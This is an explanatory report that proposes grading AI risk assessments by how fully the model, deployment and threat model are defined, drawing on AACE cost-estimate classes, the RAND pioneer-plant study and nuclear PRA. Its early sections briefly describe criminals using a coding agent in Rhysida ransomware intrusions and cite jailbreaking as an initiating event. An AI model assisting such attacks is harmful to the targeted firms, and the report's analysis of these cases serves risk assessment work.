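# Grading AI risk assessments by how fully the system is defined

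## What an AI risk assessment assumes, and what existing scales grade

An AI risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of how likely an AI system is to cause given harms, and how severe those harms would be. Developers, outside evaluators and regulators write these assessments both before and after a system is released. The system may be a product with millions of users or a plan for something nobody has trained yet. Engineers who estimate construction costs also work on projects at different stages of design, and they label each estimate with a class, from 5 (least designed) to 1 (most designed). No published scheme appears to label AI risk assessments this way.

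A developer or an insurer might ask whether a new AI coding agent will increase ransomware attacks on small firms over the next year. A coding agent is an AI that writes and runs software with some independence. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, and many gangs now steal the data as well. Criminals already use coding agents in ransomware attacks. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes a server that researchers at the security firm CloudSEK found after an affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware group left it open to the internet. The affiliate had used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, to do reconnaissance, build tools and carry the operation over from one session to the next. A human still chose the targets and approved sensitive actions. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How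 Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in attacks on an estimated 62 organisations.

Estimating how much a particular new agent would add to all this is harder, and the estimate depends heavily on what the assessor knows about the agent.

### The model, the deployment and the threat model

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as evidence about risk. Nobody can run one if the developer has only planned the model, meaning the trained AI itself in a particular version. The assessor then has to forecast from earlier models and the developer's intentions. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that evaluations of a finished model still give only a lower bound on its capabilities, because failing to bring out a capability does not prove that the model lacks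 it. That lower bound is still very useful, because if testers have watched the agent break into a practice network, the assessor no longer has to forecast whether it can.

Now suppose the model exists, but the company has not decided which tools the agent will have or who may use it. These decisions are part of deployment, which covers who can use the model, with what tools, permissions and safeguards, and at what scale. One version might only suggest code to registered business customers while the developer watches for misuse. Another might be a free download that anyone can use against a live network. Both could contain the same model and get the same evaluation scores, but the expected number of extra attacks would be very different. In the Rhysida case, the criminal wrote some of the permissions. IntelFusions reports that the handover notes included an instruction to the agent not to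 validate stolen credentials without the operator's approval. An assessor who relies on the developer's permission settings therefore assumes that the developer will control the agent's permissions.

The last gap is the attacker. A threat model describes a route to harm, including who or what causes it, by which steps, and against which target. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the threat models that major developers commonly use, in which their products help build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. "Carry out cyberattacks" is closer to a broad category of harm than to a route, and for small firms the route matters a great deal. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, includes a February 2026 case in which a low-skill attacker used several commercial AI services and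 credentials stolen in past incidents to get into devices with weak passwords and no second login check. The Rhysida affiliate, by contrast, had custom tools and the group's own encryption software. This person scanned hundreds of thousands of UK hostnames for one software flaw without a confirmed hit, and succeeded only through leaked passwords and a single unpatched flaw in another program. AI may have supplied much of the skill in the first case. In the second it clearly saved labour, but it is hard to tell whether it led to break-ins that would not otherwise have happened.

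That difference is usually called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using the AI. Its size depends on who the person is and what the AI is compared with, so both have to be specified. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. Researchers can measure uplift with a controlled trial, comparing people who have the model with people who don't. However, developers' written thresholds often don't include a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's threshold for cyber attacks. The threshold specifies the attacker (moderately skilled, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations), the task (finding valuable new vulnerabilities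 and automating their exploitation) and the comparison (publicly available research and tools), but it describes the required uplift only as "material". The reviewers gave the developer 25% for how well it had quantified its thresholds. That seems fair, although this threat model is already fairly well defined compared with one that says only "carry out cyberattacks".

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) gives a way to see how the gaps combine. It breaks accidents into chains of events and estimates the probability and consequences of each chain. Analysts of nuclear plants, for example, use it to estimate how likely various sequences of failures are to end in damage to the reactor core. A chain often starts from an initiating event. In a factory that might be the failure of a piece of equipment; for AI, PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* gives the example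 of a hostile user who "jailbreaks" the system, meaning that the user gets past its safeguards. Wisakanto and colleagues write a simplified chain for misuse like this, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

In the ransomware example, the first factor depends mainly on the model, the second on the deployment and the attackers who can reach it, and the third on the attack route and the targeted firms' defences. If, to take invented numbers, the assessor can only place the first factor between 0.1 and 1 and each of the others between 0.01 and 0.1, multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 100,000 and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 100, a thousandfold range. If tests then show that the capability is certainly present, the low end rises to 1 in 10,000 and the range shrinks to a hundredfold.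 The plausible range is narrower than this in both cases, because the low ends would rarely all be right together, and neither would the high ends. The test result is, if anything, bad news about the agent's safety, but it makes the estimate more precise.

An assessment could carry a grade for how much of the model, the deployment and the threat model was specified when the assessment was written. That amount is its level of definition, and the grade is its definition class, which runs from 5 for the least defined assessments to 1 for the most defined. Nobody seems to have published such classes for AI, so any set of them is only illustrative for now.

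The main argument for a grade is that people repeat numbers without their caveats. "One chance in a thousand" looks the same on a slide whether it describes a planned agent or one that has been on sale for a year. But a single digit combines three different things, and a careful reader could learn more from the list of assumptions. The value of a grade also depends largely on whether better-defined assessments are more accurate. Cost engineers can compare their estimates with the final bill, but there are few outcomes against which to check estimates of severe AI harms. Wisakanto and colleagues call the validation of estimates for rare or so far unseen events a significant hurdle. Attackers can also change their methods after the assessor has carefully specified them, a problem that doesn't arise when estimating the cost of a bridge.

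### Maturity and expected harm

Some existing scales look as if they already do this job. Maturity models are the most familiar. They grade organisations by how developed their practices are, and they have a long history in software and cybersecurity. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, built one on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary set of practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their questionnaire has 60 statements under nine topics, such as "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems". For each statement an evaluator judges three things as low, medium or high:

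- how much of NIST's advice the company's practice covers;
- how robust the practice is, for instance whether trained staff carry it out regularly and with enough resources;
- how varied a set of people, inside and outside the company, contribute to it.

Three high ratings give a score of 5, and three low ratings give a score of 1. The evaluator must also provide the evidence for each score.

The evaluator uses only the statements that suit the AI system's stage of development: planning and design, data collection and model building, or deployment. This may be why maturity and definition are easy to confuse. The stage itself earns no points, so a firm whose coding agent exists only as a plan could score 5 on every planning statement, while a firm with a finished, fully documented agent on the market could score 2. Dotan and colleagues also decided to score what a company does to manage risk,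 not how well it works in practice. They acknowledge that this leaves room for "ethics washing", where a firm looks responsible on paper while its systems continue to cause harm.

Other organisational scores have the same limit. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit research organisation, published a maturity model for AI adoption more generally, with headings such as user trust and the monitoring of AI products in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives percentage scores to developers' written policies. A good score on any of these is some reason to trust the people who wrote an assessment, but it doesn't show whether they were assessing a product or a proposal.

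Risk tiers sort systems by how much harm assessors expect from them, with a response fixed in advance for each tier. Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, PRA for AI, produces numbers that assessors could use to assign such tiers. Assessors give each scenario a harm severity level from 1 to 6. Level 1 starts at one death or $10 million in damage, level 2 at 20 deaths or $200 million, and level 6 at 500 million deaths. A table then combines severity with likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, if misuse of the coding agent would cause $200 million in damage and has odds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, its risk level is 5. The level is also 5 for any higher odds, so the scale is coarse at that end. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that such levels could trigger anything from continued monitoring to a halt in deployment.

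A planned agent and a released one can both receive that 5, but a regulator might reasonably respond to them differently. With the planned agent, it may make sense to first demand a decision about who will get access. That information already exists for the released agent, so the 5 is a reason to change something.

### Depth of analysis: the PRA for AI framework

The scale closest to a definition grade, at least by name, is also part of PRA for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a non-profit project, built the framework to extend PRA from nuclear power and aerospace to general-purpose AI. They put it into a spreadsheet workbook, which was an alpha version in initial user testing at the time of their 2025 paper.

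Assessors work through a list of "aspects" of the system in four categories: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, its affordances (the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act) and the parts of the world that could be harmed. For each aspect, they hold the others fixed and ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level. They turn the answers into scenarios and rate each for severity and likelihood.

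How far assessors take this depends on the Assessment Maturity Level (AML), which they choose at the start. There are eleven levels, from AML-008 to AML-221, and the digits follow a pattern in nearly all of them. The first digit rises as assessors move from broad groups of aspects to individual ones. A middle digit of 2 means they also study interactions between aspects. A final digit of 1 means they also use "propagation operators", a catalogue of ways harm can spread or grow as it passes through society.

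AML-010 is a first pass in which an assessor of the coding agent would write and rate scenarios for each broad group in turn. One entry might concern the agent's knowledge of cybersecurity, and another its access to live computer systems. In AML-120, the assessor considers the individual aspects within each of the same groups, then makes a second-order pass, using a matrix to check how aspects combine. The assessor would write a new scenario for an agent with both the security knowledge and the live access, since together they may permit an attack that neither permits alone. On the project's website, PRA for AI, the developers offer the workbook with AML-120 for teams already selected, and they recommend it as a balanced, standard assessment.

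The level therefore records which analyses the assessors carried out. Each finished assessment gets a code such as AML-120-v0.9.1-alpha-T, which gives the protocol, the workbook version and whether a team did the work. The code does not show how fully the AI was defined. Wisakanto and colleagues intend the framework for use at any stage from before development to deployment, so a diligent team could run AML-221 on a planned coding agent while a hurried assessor ran AML-010 on one with a million users. In practice, more fully defined systems probably get deeper assessments, because it is hard to study how an agent's knowledge and tools interact before anyone has chosen the tools. The protocol does not require this, however, and for a planned system every extra scenario rests on further assumptions about what the developer will build.

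The workbook does contain the information a definition grade would need. Before starting on scenarios, assessors fill in a set of system fields in the framework's Risk Assessment Entry Log, four of which are relevant here.

| Entry log field | What assessors record | Bearing on definition |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact release or build, any further training or compression, and the date of access | Identifies the model |
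| Generational scope | The versions that the assessment covers, from a single build to a whole product line with expected future versions | Shows whether part of the subject does not exist yet |
| System-level assumptions | Architecture, operating context, intended uses, plug-in access, and safeguards that are in place or assumed | Mostly describes the deployment |
| Access level | What the assessors could do with the system, such as query it remotely or inspect its internal parameters | Affects the evidence more than the definition |

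Access level refers to the assessors' access during the assessment. The public's access after release belongs under the system-level assumptions. Assessors with full access to a model can still know very little about its eventual users.

The log has no system field for the threat model. Assessors record it in the entries for individual scenarios, along with the starting aspect, the main steps towards harm, their assumptions, the quality of the evidence and how far the result would shift if a critical assumption changed. Together, the system fields and scenario entries cover the model, the deployment and the threat model. Wisakanto and colleagues remark that this documentation makes it possible to grade or verify an assessment, but they do not set out a grading scheme. Most of the documentation is free text, so somebody would have to write rules for turning it into a grade. "Single build,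 version 2.1, no direct internet access" clearly describes a better-defined system than "all models in this series, including next year's, with standard safeguards assumed", but many real entries would fall somewhere between the two.

The framework's treatment of likelihood strengthens the case for a separate grade. Assessors pick one of nine bands, rather than a single probability, for the chance that an outcome of a given severity occurs within a set time frame, such as one year or five. The top band, LL-8, runs from 1 in 10 up to certainty. LL-7 runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and each band below it is ten times less likely, down to LL-1, which covers 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. The lowest band, LL-0, is for odds of 1 in a trillion or less, with examples such as building a perpetual motion machine. No band covers odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. This gap doesn't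 affect the ransomware question, but it could matter in assessing a very unlikely catastrophe.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands to avoid false precision. They explain that the width of a band stands in for uncertainty figures that assessors would otherwise have to work out case by case. This saves a lot of work, but it also means that the width is the same however much the assessors know. The thousandfold range in the ransomware example, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, fills three bands, LL-4 to LL-6. With damage at severity level 2, those bands correspond to risk levels 2, 3 and 4. Assessors may enter more than one combination of severity and likelihood for a scenario, and they can record their doubts in the log. But the summary report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, and teams that disagree settle on the highest estimate that remains after discussion.

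So the card would show a 4. This is defensible as a guard against underestimating risk, but an undecided deployment then tends to raise the headline number, even though the assessors have only a wider range of possible values. A reader cannot tell whether a 4 came from testing or from not knowing who the users would be. The score lacks an accuracy range, an interval in which the true value should fall with a stated confidence. Wisakanto and colleagues list something close to this, formal error bars on assessors' estimates, among the subjects for future research.

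## Cost estimates: five classes set by project definition

A company that wants a new chemical plant usually estimates its cost several times. The first estimate may be based on little more than the type of plant, its location and its capacity, while the last uses complete designs and suppliers' quotations. AACE International, a professional association of cost engineers, defines the classes used to distinguish these estimates.

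### From four types to five classes

AACE International's *Guide to Cost Estimate Classification Systems* (2022) dates the idea to 1958, when the association's Estimating Methods Committee published its first guideline. The committee proposed four types of estimate: order of magnitude, preliminary, definitive and detailed. It described the purpose, accuracy and methods of each, and the information available to the estimator. It held that accuracy improves as engineers define more of the project, and AACE has kept that principle since.

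By the 1990s, companies in the process industries, which make products such as chemicals and refined oil, had widely adopted "stage-gate" procedures, which split the planning of a project into stages. At the end of each stage, the company decided whether to pay for the next. The most common procedures had five stages, so in 1997 AACE replaced its four types of estimate with five classes.

AACE also replaced the names with numbers, because the names wrongly suggested a particular use, method or accuracy. *Cost Estimate Classification System* (Christensen and Dysert, 2011), the process-industry guideline, lists other names in use for each class, and "authorization" appears under both Class 4 and Class 3. The 1958 types had fixed plus-or-minus figures for accuracy. Each class now has a range of possible values for the low end and another for the high end, because a copy of an existing plant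 is much easier to estimate than the first of its kind.

AACE chose five classes partly for convenience. Its general guideline, which the engineering firm HDR reprints in its *Future64 Cost Estimating Technical Memorandum* (2022), explains that companies commonly used three to five categories, and that merging classes is easier than splitting one. Twelve further guidelines now adapt the scheme to particular industries, from mining to nuclear power. ASTM, a standards organisation, has a similar standard for estimates in any industry, which also classifies them mainly by project definition.

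### The classes for process plants

The process-industry guideline ties each class to a key deliverable, a document the design team must produce. The simplest is a block flow diagram, which shows the main stages as boxes. Process flow diagrams add the major equipment and the flows between items. Piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs) add the pipes, valves and controls. Christensen and Dysert's 2011 revision sets out the classes as follows.

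| Class | Share of full definition | Key deliverable | Typical method | Typical use | Accuracy range: low end; high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–2% | Block flow diagram agreed by key stakeholders | Scaling by capacity, statistical models, judgement or analogy | Screening concepts | −20% to −50%; +30% to +100% |
| 4 | 1–15% | Process flow diagrams issued for design | Multiplying up from equipment costs, or statistical models | Studying feasibility | −15% to −30%; +20% to +50% |
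| 3 | 10–40% | P&IDs issued for design | Semi-detailed unit costs, often for whole assemblies | Authorising or controlling a budget | −10% to −20%; +10% to +30% |
| 2 | 30–75% | All specifications and datasheets complete | Detailed unit costs, with assumed quantities where the design is unfinished | Controlling costs or bidding | −5% to −15%; +5% to +20% |
| 1 | 65–100% | All deliverables complete | Detailed unit costs from actual design quantities | Checking other estimates or bidding | −3% to −10%; +3% to +15% |

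The percentages in the second column are only a rough guide. To assign a class, the estimator goes through a checklist of 26 items, ten of general project data and sixteen engineering documents. Piping and instrumentation diagrams, for instance, can be missing at Class 5, should at least be started at Class 4, and should be complete at Class 3. Information about soil and groundwater goes from none at Class 5 to preliminary at Class 4 and defined at Class 3.

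The percentages also overlap, so a project that is 12% defined could be in Class 4 or Class 3. For a near-copy of an existing plant, engineers may only need to mark up the old P&IDs, and they can reach Class 3 after a small share of the total engineering work. A plant with new technology needs much more work to reach Class 3.

AACE has revised the guideline since 2011, but the principles appear to be the same. The summary of AACE International's *Cost Estimate Classification System* (2020) still calls it a guideline rather than a standard and warns that definition alone does not determine accuracy. The general guideline, also revised in 2020, keeps the five classes, the same percentages and the rule about key deliverables. Because it covers every industry, it expresses accuracy as a multiple of the best Class 1 range. If that range is −5% to +10%, a Class 5 range is 4 to 20 times as wide.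 The process-industry percentages are more usable, because the top multiple, taken literally, gives a range of −100% to +200%, which includes a project cost of zero.

The general guideline also compares what the estimates cost to prepare, excluding the design work behind them. For a $100 million project, its figures imply about $5,000 for a Class 5 estimate and $50,000 to $500,000 for a Class 1 estimate.

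### A $100 million estimate

Suppose an estimator puts the cost of a plant at $100 million. If this is a Class 5 estimate, the accuracy range could be as wide as $50 million to $200 million or as narrow as $80 million to $130 million. A Class 3 estimate of the same amount has a range of $80 million to $130 million at its widest and $90 million to $110 million at its narrowest. The narrowest Class 5 range is therefore the same as the widest Class 3 range. Christensen and Dysert say this could happen if, for example, the Class 5 estimate is for a repeat project with good cost records and the Class 3 estimate is for a different project with new technology.

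The $100 million includes contingency, an allowance for costs that the estimator expects to arise but can't yet itemise. For example, the estimator might have listed $85 million of equipment, materials and labour, then added $15 million of contingency. AACE's ranges typically assume a contingency set at 50% confidence, so the final cost is as likely to be above $100 million as below it.

The ranges carry about 80% confidence, so if the estimator has judged the risks well, roughly eight in ten such projects should finish inside the range. If the chances are equal on each side, one of the other two would typically cost more than the top figure and one less than the bottom. The high side of the range is usually longer, so overruns tend to be bigger than underruns even though they are no more common, and the average final cost is above $100 million. A company that budgets for many plants in this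 way should expect to overspend in total, even if every estimate is sound.

### Rules for assigning a class

Only the level of project definition determines the class. The other columns in the table describe what is typical of each class, and estimators can depart from them. Someone who spends months on a detailed calculation for a plant with only a block flow diagram still has a Class 5 estimate. Conversely, some software can produce Class 3 designs and estimates for repetitive projects from a few basic inputs.

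People don't always set the class by project definition. In a memorandum for a study of 2.7 miles of interstate highway in St. Louis, HDR planned to prepare Class 4 estimates because AACE recommends that class for concept and feasibility studies and because the design would be about 5% complete. In the guideline attached to the memorandum, use is secondary, and AACE warns against setting the class by percentage. Class 4 may well be right, since 5% falls in no other class's band. However, the general guideline has no checklist of documents, while AACE's separate version for roads and railways does.

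Each class is also a threshold. An estimate doesn't reach Class 3 until every key deliverable has the required status, and there are no intermediate classes. If a few less critical documents lag behind, the estimator can call the estimate "Class 3 with exceptions" and list those documents. A scoring system such as the Construction Industry Institute's Project Definition Rating Index instead adds up progress across a long list of items, so a project can score well while an essential document remains unsigned. The threshold prevents this, but it also means that two Class 4 estimates can differ a lot, because one may be a single document short of Class 3.

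Large projects often combine several kinds of construction, and AACE International recommends classifying each part separately. The process plant might be at Class 3 while the power and water systems that serve it are at Class 4. AACE cautions that approving the plant alone may then be unwise, because later decisions about the utilities could force major changes to the plant.

The class does not guarantee the quality of the work. If a contract requires only "a Class 3 estimate", the contractor has to use the right documents but could still use poor price data or make careless assumptions. A client who wants a good estimate also has to specify the methods and checks.

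The class does not determine the accuracy range either. Each project needs its own risk analysis, because accuracy also depends on factors such as the complexity of the plant, the quality of past cost data and the skill of the estimator. The general guideline warns that a full set of finished documents can be misleading if they rest on assumptions about new technology that may not work as expected. It adds that pressure within an organisation to reach a predetermined figure can bias an estimate of any class.

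All the ranges assume that the project's scope stays the same. If the company decides to double the plant's capacity, the original range no longer applies. This is a problem for estimates made decades ahead, because the scope is almost certain to change. AACE allows such an estimate to be Class 5 if the owner will update it regularly for changes in scope and technology, as regulators may require for the future dismantling of a nuclear plant. The range then covers only the current scope. Otherwise, AACE says the estimate should be unclassified, or "Class 10" if the organisation's procedures require a number, and it has no standard accuracy range. In either case, the estimator must document the basis of the estimate.

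### Why full funding usually comes at Class 3

Under stage-gate procedures, companies release money as uncertainty falls. At Class 5, a company typically pays only for enough work to define the project a little better. AACE sets the Class 3 requirements for each industry at the point where most reasonably prudent decision makers could commit the whole budget. For a process plant, this is when the piping and instrumentation diagrams are ready for detailed design and the lists of major equipment are essentially complete.

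Waiting longer would make the estimate more accurate, but the extra definition is expensive. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, put the cost of design at 10% or more of a plant's total cost in some cases. For a $100 million plant, a company that waited for Class 1 might spend most of $10 million before deciding whether to build. In return, the widest accuracy range would shrink from $80–130 million to $90–115 million. The narrower range would probably change the decision only if the project was marginal.

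Some industries fund projects at other points. Oil producers may commit at Class 4, because they must sign development agreements early. Governments often wait to fund infrastructure until Class 2, when they have received contractors' bids.

### The RAND study of pioneer plants

Merrow and colleagues also tested whether better-defined projects have more accurate estimates. They did the study at RAND, a US research organisation, for the Department of Energy, which was considering plants to make synthetic fuels from sources such as coal and shale. Too few of those existed to analyse, so the researchers used 44 broadly similar plants in the United States and Canada, with confidential data from 34 firms. Most of the plants were "pioneer" plants, which used some technology commercially for the first time.

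Forty of the plants had usable cost data, with 106 estimates in total. The researchers divided each estimate by the plant's final cost, so 100% is a perfect estimate and 50% means the plant cost twice as much as expected. They first converted both figures to constant dollars, adjusted for changes in the plant's capacity or products, and removed the cost of strikes, bad weather and regulations introduced after the estimate. But if engineers discovered that the process needed a more expensive alloy, the extra cost counted as an estimating error, because the owner had not chosen to build something different.

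RAND numbers its classes in the opposite order to AACE, from 0 for estimates made during research and development to 4 for those made when engineering was nearly complete.

| RAND class | Number of estimates | Average estimate as a share of final cost | Standard deviation | Range conventionally expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least defined) | 7 | 49% | 23 points | 60–140% |
| 1 | 18 | 62% | 23 points | 70–130% |
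| 2 | 30 | 78% | 15 points | 80–120% |
| 3 | 27 | 83% | 12 points | 90–110% |
| 4 (most defined) | 24 | 93% | 8 points | 95–105% |

The estimates improved at every step, and their spread generally narrowed. But they were too low, and the average in every class fell below the range the industry expected. At the average ratio for Class 0, a plant estimated at $100 million would cost about $204 million, slightly more than the top of AACE's widest Class 5 range. That comparison is rough because there were only seven Class 0 estimates and the researchers could not adjust for differences in contingency.

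Inflation, regulation, bad luck and changes in scope together explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall, though firms often blamed such overruns on the first three. Merrow and colleagues suggest several reasons why a lack of definition makes estimates too low rather than just scattered. Estimators leave out items that nobody has thought of yet. They often assume a hypothetical site, "Anytown, U.S.A.", which tends to be cheaper than any real one. People who want a project to go ahead also have more room for optimism when the details are vague.

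The researchers then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate effect of each factor, to explain the differences in accuracy. Their equation was:

Estimated cost ÷ final cost = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.02125I − 0.01137C + 0.00111E − dP

- N is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology new to commercial use.
- I is how much trouble impurities in the process caused during development, from 0 to 5.
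- C is the number of linked process steps, a measure of complexity.
- E is the percentage of three easily forgotten items that the estimate includes: land, initial stocks and the cost of staff before opening.
- P is the level of project definition, from 2 (best) to 8 (worst). It adds a four-point score for engineering progress to an average score for knowledge of the site layout, the soil and groundwater, and the environmental and safety requirements.
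- d is 0.04011 for a process that is close to commercial use or already in it, and 0.06361 for one still in research and development.

Suppose a plant has five process steps, an estimate that includes one of the three items, and a poor definition score of 6. If it uses only proven technology and has no trouble with impurities, the predicted ratio is 0.86, so a plant estimated at $100 million would cost $116 million. If instead half the cost goes on new technology, impurities cause a lot of trouble (a score of 4) and the process is still in development, the ratio drops to 0.49 and the final cost rises to about $206 million.

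If the company finishes developing the process and improves the definition score to 4, the predicted cost of the pioneer plant falls to $141 million for the same $100 million estimate. The forecast error is still larger than for the poorly defined conventional plant, so a definition grade alone would rank the two in the wrong order. Complexity matters less in this example. Five extra process steps would lower the ratio by about 6 percentage points, while making half the plant new would lower it by 15.

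The equation accounted for 83% of the variation in the ratios. Nearly half of its predictions were within 5 percentage points of the actual ratio, and 94% were within 15. These figures probably overstate its accuracy somewhat, because the researchers tried many combinations of factors and tested the equation on the same estimates they used to build it. The 106 estimates also came from only 40 plants, so many were affected by the same unexpected problems. Firms supplied the data after the plants were built, and engineers who remembered a costly problem with impurities may have rated it more serious than they would have at the time. Merrow and colleagues advise companies to fit a similar equation to their own past projects before relying on it.

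Still, the study is good evidence for AACE's decision to classify estimates by project definition rather than by method. Merrow and colleagues found that the choice of method depended largely on the information available, so they learned little more about an estimate's reliability from knowing its method. They warn that an elaborate estimate built on uncertain plans is no more reliable than a quick one, and that managers may trust it too much.

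A plant can also work badly even if its cost estimate was accurate. Of the 43 plants with production data, 22 failed to reach 85% of their design capacity, the usual minimum goal, in the second six months after start-up.

### Overruns after full funding

More recent figures suggest that managers still expect too much accuracy. Hollmann reports in *Improve Your Contingency Estimates for More Realistic Project Budgets* that the average large project in the chemical process industries overruns its approved budget by 21%, even though the budget includes contingency, and that one in ten overruns by more than 70%.

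If those budgets came from Class 3 estimates, as is usual, large overruns are much more common than AACE's ranges imply. For a $100 million budget, AACE's widest Class 3 range ends at $130 million, and roughly one project in ten should cost more than that. On Hollmann's figures, one in ten costs more than $170 million. Some of the difference may come from changes in scope, which AACE's ranges exclude but a company's accounts may include. The owner still has to pay for those changes. According to AACE's 2022 guide, the high end can be more than twice the published value for complex projects or companies with weak project systems. Hollmann was the guide's main contributor, so it does not independently confirm his figures.

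The same article, in *Chemical Engineering* (2014), explains why companies often quote much tighter ranges, such as ±10%, when they approve a project. These ranges usually reflect how confident the estimators are that they have priced the given scope correctly. The estimators assume that nothing will change, no risks will materialise and managers will control the project very well. These assumptions may be reasonable for a contractor whose responsibility ends with the contract, but rarely for the owner. In an earlier paper, *Estimate Accuracy* (2012), Hollmann compared more than 50 years of research with managers' expectations and accused many cost engineers of encouraging those expectations with unreliable risk analysis.

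Hollmann finds that small projects often cost significantly less than their approved budgets, although AACE's process-industry table gives the same ranges for projects of every size.

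## Reactors and the Space Shuttle: risk estimates before and after operation

Accident risks are harder to check than costs, because a plant that melts down on average once in 20,000 years will probably have the same accident record for decades as one that never does. Nuclear power and spaceflight allow a rough check, since both industries have long used PRA and have had serious accidents.

### The Reactor Safety Study

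In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a NASA presentation (Boyer, 2018), describes the study as the first modern PRA. Its analysts estimated that a US commercial reactor would have a core meltdown about once in 20,000 years of operation.

In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable, after a review group concluded that the analysts had greatly understated their uncertainty. Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to Boyer, the study had gone unused until then, but it offered insights into the accident that would have been hard to get any other way. The chains of events it described were useful even though few people trusted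 its overall risk figure.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, compares the estimated total with operating experience. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the estimate. Benjamin and colleagues think only Fukushima came from a risk that the analysts had properly counted. The Three Mile Island accident became a core melt mainly because the control room had inadequate diagnostic equipment, which the risk study had not considered. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analysts did not yet model. Without those two accidents, the rate is about one per 15,000 reactor-years, which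 is close to the estimate.

The factor of four is uncertain. If the true rate had been one in 20,000, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents. The study covered US plants, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the early risk may have been ten times the estimate, because the first two accidents happened within 4,000 reactor-years, but choosing a period that ends soon after the second accident tends to exaggerate the rate. The causes are better evidence than the rate, because the analysis omitted something important to two of the three accidents.

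### A standard for unfinished reactor designs

In February 2021 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society issued ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4-2021, a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) standard for advanced non-light-water reactors, which use coolants such as gas, molten salt or liquid metal instead of ordinary water. Developers often need a PRA long before a plant is built, so the detail, completeness and fidelity the standard requires depend on how much design and operating information exists. Analysts must also address the assumptions they make where information is missing. At an operating plant they can inspect the building, interview the operators and count pump failures, but for a plant that has not been built they may have only drawings and failure records from similar equipment elsewhere.

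NRC's *Demonstrating the Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2021), a staff draft rather than an official position, explains how the regulator's staff judge such a PRA. They consider its scope (the measures of risk, operating states and causes of accidents it covers), its level of detail, the technical quality of its analyses, and its "plant representation", which is how closely it matches the plant. Plant representation is the closest of these to a level of definition. A very detailed PRA can still represent a plant badly if the designers have since changed the design.

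The draft also lists the regulations that apply at each stage. The table is for a developer that first gets approval for a standard design and then gets a combined licence to build and run a particular plant.

| Stage | What the developer or operator must do |
|---|---|
| Certification of a standard design | Describe the PRA for that design and its results |
| Application for a combined licence | Update the PRA for the site and any design changes, then describe the plant-specific PRA and its results |
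| First loading of fuel | Have a PRA that estimates both core damage and radioactive releases, covering every operating mode and type of initiating event for which an NRC-endorsed standard existed a year earlier |
| Operation | Maintain the PRA, and upgrade it every four years to cover what newly endorsed standards cover |
| Application to renew the licence | Extend the PRA to all operating modes and all initiating events |

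The first update deals with a problem that RAND found in cost estimates, which priced plants for "Anytown, U.S.A." instead of a specific site. A certified reactor design may also have no site, so its PRA can't fully account for local earthquakes or floods. Southern Company's *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* (2019), an industry report for the US Department of Energy, includes the risk analyst John Garrick's advice not to put off work on external hazards like these. The advice is sensible because a developer who waits for a site may then have to redesign the building.

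According to the same report, designers can use a design-stage PRA to compare options, choose the accidents that the plant must withstand, set reliability targets for equipment and check that there are enough layers of protection. Analysts add scope and detail as the design and site become final. Several of these uses are comparisons, which can be correct even when the risk estimates are far off. If analysts underestimate the risk of two cooling systems by the same factor, they will still rank the safer one first. The ranking may be wrong if one system uses newer technology with more hidden faults, because analysts may underestimate its risk by more. Developers can also use a PRA to show that a design meets the NRC's safety goals, which requires the total risk estimate to be about right.

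The NRC's guide to the standard, RG 1.247, endorses it as one acceptable way to show that a PRA is good enough for a particular use. AACE, by contrast, sets an estimate's class by project definition, whatever the estimate is for. According to NRC's *Endorsement of ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard*, the staff issued the guide in March 2022 for a two-year trial that began that May. They extended the trial in early 2024 to get more practical experience with the guide, which still had trial status in April 2025. It does not give final staff positions, so the NRC may revise it.

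### The Shuttle's risk, flight by flight

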